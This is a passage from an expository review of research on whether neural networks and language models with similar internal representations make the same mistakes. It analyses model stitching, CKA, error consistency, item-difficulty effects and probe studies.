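The dividing line between the stages is uncertain, though. Usama and Chang place it at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. This is not the same as the layer where the answer becomes fixed, because a wrong answer can become fixed without any sign in the model that it is wrong. Probes for correctness were also weak in this study. A probe trained on one model and applied to another was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome.

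The low score is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. When Usama and Chang grouped layers by depth alone, CKA was 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones, so the drop to 0.274 may depend on how they assigned layers to the two stages. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the direction of the finding is more credible than its size.

They used the same probes to test whether models use the information they share. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a larger set of problems. They take this to mean that the models encode the information without relying on it. But the probes detected little, so removing what they detected was unlikely to change many answers. Also, a signal about whether an answer is correct need not help produce that answer.

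### Equal accuracy with different representations

Conversely, Braun and colleagues proved that networks can match in performance and still differ internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether this happens when two networks differ only in the order in which they learned.

He trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same pictures in the same sequence. Mutlu measured the remaining internal difference as

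H = 1 − (average CKA of two hidden layers)

so 0 means that the representations match. He counted a pair as matched in behaviour once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

Sixteen of the 20 pairs reached this point within 10,000 training steps, and their average H was then 0.139. In a separate run with five pairs, H was still 0.190 after 50,000 steps. The difference also appeared when both networks saw all ten digits throughout and only the order of upright and rotated pictures varied.

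The representations differed much more in arrangement than in content. When Mutlu trained new linear readouts on the frozen representations with 500 labelled examples per digit, the two groups' average accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. With 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.6 points, so the arrangement affected how easily a readout could learn from little data.

But "matched in behaviour" here means only equal accuracy. At 10,000 steps, the networks had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52% across all 20 pairs. Two networks with these error rates can disagree on at most 2.9% of pictures, which happens if they never get the same picture wrong. These networks disagreed on 2.7%. If both figures come from the same test pictures, at most about one in eight of a network's errors was on a picture the other also got wrong. The networks are therefore closer to models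 P and Q in the hypothetical exam than to two networks that behave identically, and they are not an example of models that share errors without having similar representations.

Another comparison in the study is consistent with a link between representations and answers. When Mutlu replaced the networks' ReLU with a function that lets through a small fraction of each negative activation, H after 50,000 steps was 0.115 instead of 0.155, and disagreement was 1.4% instead of 2.6%. The evidence is weak because it comes from five pairs and the drop in H was not statistically significant. The networks' accuracies were also closer after the change, which by itself can reduce disagreement.

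### Joining the halves of two networks

Model stitching tests directly whether one network's readout can use another network's representation. Researchers take the early layers of model B, the late layers of model A, and a simple trainable layer s to connect them:

stitched model(x) = A_late( s( B_early(x) ) )

Training updates only s and leaves A and B fixed. The stitching penalty is the stitched model's error rate minus A's. A penalty near zero means that A's late layers can use B's representation after a simple transformation.

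Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found small stitching penalties between image classifiers that differed in their random seed. They also found small penalties between networks trained with labels and networks that had learned most of their layers without them. In one such comparison, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points. A representation from a network trained on more data could improve a weaker network. Early layers from an untrained network caused large penalties, so the connecting layer alone could not explain the small ones.

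Bansal and colleagues see stitching's ability to ignore irrelevant features as an advantage over CKA. Adding a thousand neurons with random activations to a representation lowers CKA, but the connecting layer can learn to discard those neurons.

In this work, networks trained for the same task could be stitched together at every layer. The late layers became incompatible when the networks had learned from different labels, for instance when one was trained only to separate animals from objects. Even then, the first half of that network was as good as that of a standard classifier. Usama and Chang are therefore only partly right to cite this work as evidence that stitching fails in late layers.

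Two models can have a low penalty without sharing any errors. In the earlier example with 100 questions, two models were each right on 90 and had no errors in common. If we feed model B's representation into model A's readout unchanged, the readout gives B's answers. The stitched model is right on 90 questions, just like A, so the penalty is zero.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, went further and stitched together networks that respond to entirely different information. They trained one network to classify patches of plain colour and another to classify grey handwritten digits. A model stitched from the colour network's early layers and the digit network's late layers classified the colours with 100% accuracy, although the digit network had never learned anything about colour. The next table shows some other combinations. In Stylized ImageNet, a picture's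 texture no longer indicates its class, so a classifier has to rely on shape.

| Early part | Late part | Accuracy to match | Joined before the first block | Joined before the final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | Stylized ImageNet classifier | 60.2% | 58.4% | 74.3% |
| Stylized ImageNet classifier | ImageNet classifier | 76.1% | 10.6% | 49.2% |
| Ten-class ImageNet pictures | Birdsong classifier | 78.0% | 15.4% | 88.4% |
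| Clusters of random numbers | ImageNet classifier | 76.1% | 4.8% | 100% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where Smith and colleagues replaced a network's early layers with random numbers generated in clusters, one for each class. The connecting layer only had to send each cluster to a region that the late layers already assigned to some class. When they made comparable clusters for the digit task overlap more, accuracy fell. They conclude that stitching mostly detects whether a representation separates the classes and does not reveal which features separate them.

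Two models that stitching rates as compatible may not share the same blind spots. Suppose all the 3s in the training pictures are on a green background and all the 7s are on a red one. A classifier that uses colour and one that uses shape will both do well on similar pictures, and stitching will rate them as compatible. But given a 7 on a green background, the colour classifier answers "3" and the shape classifier answers "7".

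In another experiment, Smith and colleagues cut a network in two and stitched the halves back together with a simple connecting layer. They trained that layer on labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitched network learned the shifted labels well, especially when the cut was in the later layers. Its representations were identical to the original network's up to the cut, but the added layer made the two networks answer differently on nearly every picture.

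*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) responds to these results by changing what the connecting layer learns. Bansal and colleagues trained the layer to give the right answers. It can also be trained to reproduce model A's answers, including the wrong ones, which is closer to the question of shared errors. The paper argues that either goal can be too loose, because the connecting layer may produce the desired output in an unusual way. Matching A's representation only where the networks join can be too strict, since some differences there don't affect the later layers. The paper instead proposes training the connecting layer to reproduce A's activations from that point up to the last hidden layer.

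### Late layers, readouts and fine detail

The clearest evidence that similar models diverge in their readouts comes from the robust classifiers. Retraining the readout changed their agreement while their representations stayed fixed. For language models, the evidence suggests that the divergence arises in the late layers, though the size of the effect is in doubt. The two explanations overlap because everything after a middle layer of a language model is part of the readout from that layer.

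Models can also give different answers because their representations differ in details too small to affect a global similarity score. A picture close to the boundary between two classes can have nearly the same neighbours in both models and still fall on a different side of it in each. Language models may differ more in these details than their overall scores suggest, since Wu and Khosla found much lower similarity among the closest neighbours than over all pairs of texts.

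Researchers could separate these explanations with a variant of stitching. They would align model B's representations with model A's without using labels or answers, feed them into A's readout, and compare the resulting mistakes with those of both models. If the mistakes matched A's, the original disagreement came mainly from the readout, whereas if they matched B's, it came from a detail of the representation that the similarity score had missed.

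## Do shared mistakes come from shared representations, or from shared data and hard questions?

Suppose two language models give the same wrong date for a treaty. They may represent the question in the same misleading way, or both may have seen the wrong date in training. The question may also be ambiguous, or the answer key may be wrong. Counting shared errors does not distinguish these causes, which need different remedies. Adding a model trained on different text could help if the error came from the training data, but no choice of models would correct the answer key.

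### What each explanation predicts

| Possible cause | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Common training data with gaps or falsehoods | Models trained on different data share fewer mistakes |
| Hard, ambiguous or mislabelled questions | Nearly all models fail on the same questions, whatever their design |
| Tempting wrong options | Models pick the same wrong option, but their mistakes match less often in free-form answers |
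| Common ancestry or training methods | Models from one family, or with similar fine-tuning, share the most mistakes |
| Shared representations | Changing a model's representations changes its mistakes, even with the same data and questions |

Several of these causes can operate at once. Data and representations can also be part of the same explanation, because training data affect a network's answers only through its weights. If two networks mislabel huskies in snow because few training pictures show them, the gap in the data may cause the mistake by shaping the networks' representations.

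However, data can also make both representations and errors similar without one causing the other. Two language models that learned from much the same text will arrange most topics alike, which raises their CKA, and they may also repeat the same false date. The arrangement of the other topics has nothing to do with the date. This is the common-cause problem. If the relations are linear and nothing else connects similarity with shared errors, then

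r(similarity, shared errors) = r(data overlap, similarity) · r(data overlap, shared errors)

where r is a correlation across pairs of models. If both correlations on the right are 0.7, the one on the left is 0.49, which is as high as many of the correlations that researchers have found between similarity scores and predictions. It would fall to zero if we compared only pairs with the same data overlap.

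The ReSi benchmark compared models in groups of ten that differed only in their random seed. Within these groups, pairs with more similar representations also tended to make more similar predictions, which shared data cannot explain. This is some evidence for a link beyond shared data, but differences in how the training runs went could have affected both representations and predictions. If one run went badly, that model would differ from the other nine in both, which would affect nine of the 45 pairs.

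### Images that every network gets right or wrong

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, trained variants of the image classifier ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Most variants differed from the original network in one way, such as the random starting weights, the order of the training pictures, the learning rate or the architecture. Their accuracies ranged from 66% to 71%. The variants all had an error consistency of about 0.7 with the original network, regardless of what was changed. Even changing the architecture made hardly more difference than random variation in the hardware.

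To find out why, they counted how many of 13 networks classified each of the 50,000 test images correctly. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all were wrong on 14.3%. If the images were equally hard and the networks made mistakes independently, all 13 would be right on fewer than 1% of the images and would almost never all be wrong.

The pattern was similar for 11 very different models, including an adversarially trained network and OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions. Meding and colleagues call 46.0% of the images "trivial" because at least ten of the 11 models got them right, and 11.5% "impossible" because at least ten got them wrong. The remaining 42.5% were the only images on which the models could differ much.

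The extreme images are enough to produce most of the error consistency among the 13 ResNet-18 variants. On the other 37.5% of images, the variants must be right about 56% of the time to reach their average accuracy of 69%. If their errors there were independent, two variants would match on about 51% of those images. Adding the 62.5% on which all networks match, they would match on 81.5% of all images, and

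κ = (0.815 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573) = 0.57

When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images from the test set, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They conclude that these images had hidden real differences between the models.

Part of that fall comes from how the researchers chose the images. With only two models, removing every image on which both are right or both are wrong would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with 11 or 13 models but doesn't disappear. A more serious problem is that the researchers call an image "impossible" if the models fail on it, whatever the reason. If all the models shared a blind spot, the researchers would remove those images too. The experiment therefore shows where the shared errors are, but not what causes them.

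Wrong labels explain only a small part of the shared mistakes. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the test images have label errors, and found that these had only a minor influence on how many images all networks got wrong. Human judgments are better evidence that the images themselves matter. When people with no machine-learning experience were shown a trivial and an impossible image side by side, they correctly picked the one that was easier for the networks in 81% of cases. People can therefore partly tell which images are hard for the networks, despite having a very different visual system, but the test did not measure whether they found the same images hard themselves.

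### When the models define what is difficult

Differences in difficulty can make independent models look correlated. Suppose two models have the same probability eᵢ of getting question i wrong and, given that probability, err independently. If p is their overall error rate, then

error correlation = variance of eᵢ / (p(1 − p))

Suppose half the questions are so easy that neither model ever fails, and each model independently fails on 40% of the rest. Then each model's overall failure rate p is 0.2, the variance of the failure probability across questions is 0.04, and the correlation between the two models' failures is 0.25. This correlation comes entirely from differences in difficulty between the questions.

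Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Garg worked on both papers.) They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item together:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for it, and Φ turns a number into a probability. Each answer option is a separate item, and a model is scored correct on a wrong option if it does not choose it. A tempting wrong option therefore counts as a difficult item. Jo and colleagues subtracted the predicted probabilities from the models' results and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models.

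When all items were assigned the same difficulty, most models appeared strongly correlated. When difficulty could vary, the correlations became much weaker, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. On its face, this suggests that hard questions and tempting wrong options explain most of the excess agreement that Kim et al. and Goel et al. reported.

But the method estimates how hard each question is from the same models it is comparing. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between them looked like noise. The correlations rose as they added models from other companies. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the method treats the questions in it as hard, and no excess correlation remains. They saw the same effect in 40 random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) trained to predict whether a person earns more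 than $50,000. The forests seemed independent until they added other types of classifier to the analysis.

They also prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden properties of the questions would make the models independent. A flexible enough notion of difficulty can therefore explain any amount of shared error. To test this explanation properly, researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the models, such as how often people get each question wrong.

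Goel and colleagues had checked difficulty in a simpler way. They grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly and computed CAPA for each group. CAPA was nearly the same at every level of difficulty, rising slightly for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain why better models make more similar mistakes. This need not contradict the later analysis, because Goel and colleagues were explaining why similarity rises with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues were explaining its overall level. Grouping by difficulty also doesn't control for tempting wrong options, because two questions that the same number of models get wrong can differ in whether the wrong answers cluster on one option.

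### Company, architecture and fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which characteristics of a pair of models predict how often the two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The table shows how many percentage points each characteristic adds to this rate.

| Characteristic of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available |
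| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

The effect of architecture may partly reflect shared ancestry, since many models on the HuggingFace leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of another developer's model. The regression has no variable for training data or internal similarity, so either could account for some of the variation it leaves unexplained (66% on HuggingFace and 39% on Helm).

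Wrong answers can match more often as models become more accurate, even if the models don't become more alike. Suppose 5% of four-option questions are traps on which every model picks the same wrong option. On the other questions, two weak models each fail 40% of the time and two strong models each fail 10% of the time, with failures independent and wrong options picked at random. When both models in a pair are wrong, their answers match 50% of the time for the weak pair and 89% for the strong pair. Both pairs face the same traps, but the strong models make fewer other errors, so traps make up a larger share of the questions they both get wrong. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth, which may lead more accurate models to pick them.

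Their third dataset shows how an answer key can create shared errors. Twenty language models rated from 1 to 10 how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and each model's error was its rating minus a human rating. A typical pair of models from different companies had an error correlation of about 0.65. But if the human rating for a résumé is unreasonably low, both models appear to rate it too high, so some of that correlation comes from the human ratings.

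Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. They suggest this may be because developers use similar datasets for instruction tuning. They also compared Falcon3 Mamba, which is not a transformer, with transformers of similar accuracy. The table shows their CAPA scores.

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
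|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ, and that training data and fine-tuning may matter more. The first row supports this, because the two Falcon models are more alike than Falcon Mamba is to either Llama or Mistral. But the other rows suggest that architecture matters too, because in both columns Falcon Mamba is less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer is. With only one Mamba model of each type, we cannot tell whether the architecture or a difference in training is responsible.

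The higher scores after instruction tuning are also hard to interpret. CAPA uses the models' probabilities, and two models that spread their probability evenly over all options score 0 even if they are identical. If tuning makes models more confident, their CAPA can rise even if each model's top answers stay the same.

### Reading activations instead of answers

Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with models' written answers, which helps test whether shared errors depend on how models turn their representations into answers. Their 15 models came from five families and had 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims included simple facts, common misconceptions, and statements about whether a film review is positive. They presented each claim followed by "Is this claim true?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and took the difference h between the final-layer activations at that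 last word.

Their simpler probe uses the direction

w = (average h for true claims) − (average h for false claims)

and accepts a claim if h lies closer to the true average than to the false one along w. The other probe is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each activation. For the models' own answers, Gorbett and colleagues used the probability of "Yes". Because many models say "Yes" too readily, they raised the threshold until the answers accepted as many claims as the probes did. The table splits the rate at which two models both accept a false claim into the overlap expected from their error rates and the extra overlap due to correlation.

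| Source of the judgement | Expected from error rates | Added by correlation | Both accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' own answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Simple probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The gain came almost entirely from accuracy. Error correlation was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers, a difference within the margin of error. But for logistic probes, the correlation was clearly higher than for the answers, by 0.12.

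If shared errors came mainly from answering habits, such as a tendency to say "Yes", bypassing the answers with probes should have made the errors more independent. This result suggests that much of the correlation is already in the final layer or comes from the claims themselves. It does not show that similar representations cause the correlation, because Gorbett and colleagues compared the probes' errors, not the similarity of the representations.

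Some of the correlation could also come from how the probes were trained. Both probes in a pair learned from the same claims and labels, so chance quirks of that sample could push them towards the same mistakes. To test this, Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes on separate halves of the data. The error correlation fell by 0.043 for logistic probes and stayed about the same for the simple ones. The rate at which both probes accepted the same false claim did not change for either type. Training on the same items therefore explains perhaps a third of the logistic probes' extra correlation, and apparently none of the simple probes'.

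Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause of the shared errors. Separate halves of one dataset can contain the same systematic labelling mistakes, so if annotators often misread sarcastic film reviews, both probes would learn to misread them too. But the probes' errors also had a correlation of 0.36 on Geometry of Truth, a dataset of simple statements, such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", that has almost no labelling errors.

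Pairing models from different families made the simple probes' errors less correlated, but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. Part of the reason is that two families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs. They were less accurate than average, and their extra errors offset some of the benefit. When Gorbett and colleagues left those families out, cross-family pairing still lowered the correlation, from 0.36 to 0.30. Among pairs of similarly sized models, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though only 72 comparisons remained.

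They suggest that changing model families helps so little because errors concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, including popular misconceptions. If misconceptions were the main cause, we might expect the highest correlations on TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The correlation there was 0.19 for the simple probes and 0.24 for the answers, both slightly below the average across datasets. This is only weak evidence against misconceptions as the main cause, because the datasets also differ in length, format and error rates.

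Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to find shared errors among the claims that both simple probes accepted. It worked just as well with one model's activations as with both, and a logistic probe for truth did better still. They conclude that each model's activations indicate its own errors and that no joint pattern marks the shared ones. We would expect this if the claims were hard for each model separately. But the classifier was linear, so it could only add up evidence from the two models and could not detect a match between their activations. The explanation based on shared representations would predict such a match.

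### Changing the data or the representations

Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the architecture fixed, varying how much training data two models share, and measuring both their representations and their errors. Several experiments have done parts of this. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) studied how overlap in training data and in tasks affects representations. A later version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, covers models from small classifiers to large language models. It reports that, in many settings, models had more similar representations when their training data or tasks overlapped more.

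Training data also affect which errors models make. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared image classifiers whose training differed by increasing amounts, from a new random start to a different dataset. The more the training differed, the more often one classifier was right where the other was wrong, and different datasets had the largest effect. Together with the results on representations, this supports the explanation that shared data cause both similar representations and shared errors. Representations presumably changed with the data too, so the study does not rule out that they affect errors directly.

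Meding and colleagues came closest to the full experiment. In one variant, they trained the same ResNet-18 design on a separate sample of images, and its error consistency with the original network was still about 0.7. They report that their results also held when they compared the networks using RSA. Two networks can therefore fail on the same test images without having trained on the same individual images. But both samples came from ImageNet, so they would have had the same kinds of images, the same labelling rules and probably the same gaps. Language models trained on different pages of the same web may be in a similar position.

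The most direct test of representations as a cause is to change them while keeping the data, architecture and test images the same. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, did this with ResNet34 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They trained one network normally, then trained a second to minimise

classification error + λ · S

where S is how well a linear transformation of the first network's activations at a chosen layer can predict the second network's activations there, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The second network therefore had to classify the pictures correctly while representing them differently. At the middle layers, the two networks' representations became almost completely dissimilar by CKA.

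Error consistency fell from 0.52 to between 0.44 and 0.46, depending on the layer. The second network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.7% to between 94.3% and 94.6%. Combining the two networks' predictions gave an accuracy of 95.5–95.7%, slightly higher than the 95.4% from combining two ordinary networks.

Changing the representations changed the errors, but about 85% of the error consistency remained even though the networks had little in common at the chosen layer. Hard pictures and shared training data could explain what remained, since neither changed. Some of it could also come from other layers, because early and late layers stayed more similar and representations became more alike again after the affected part of the network. The penalty also removes only linear similarity, so the second network could have kept some of the same information in another form.

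The fall may not be entirely due to the representations, because adding any penalty changes how a network trains. Wald and colleagues could check this with a penalty of similar strength that does not involve the first network. Goel and colleagues say that it is an open problem how to make a language model less similar to others without harming its abilities.
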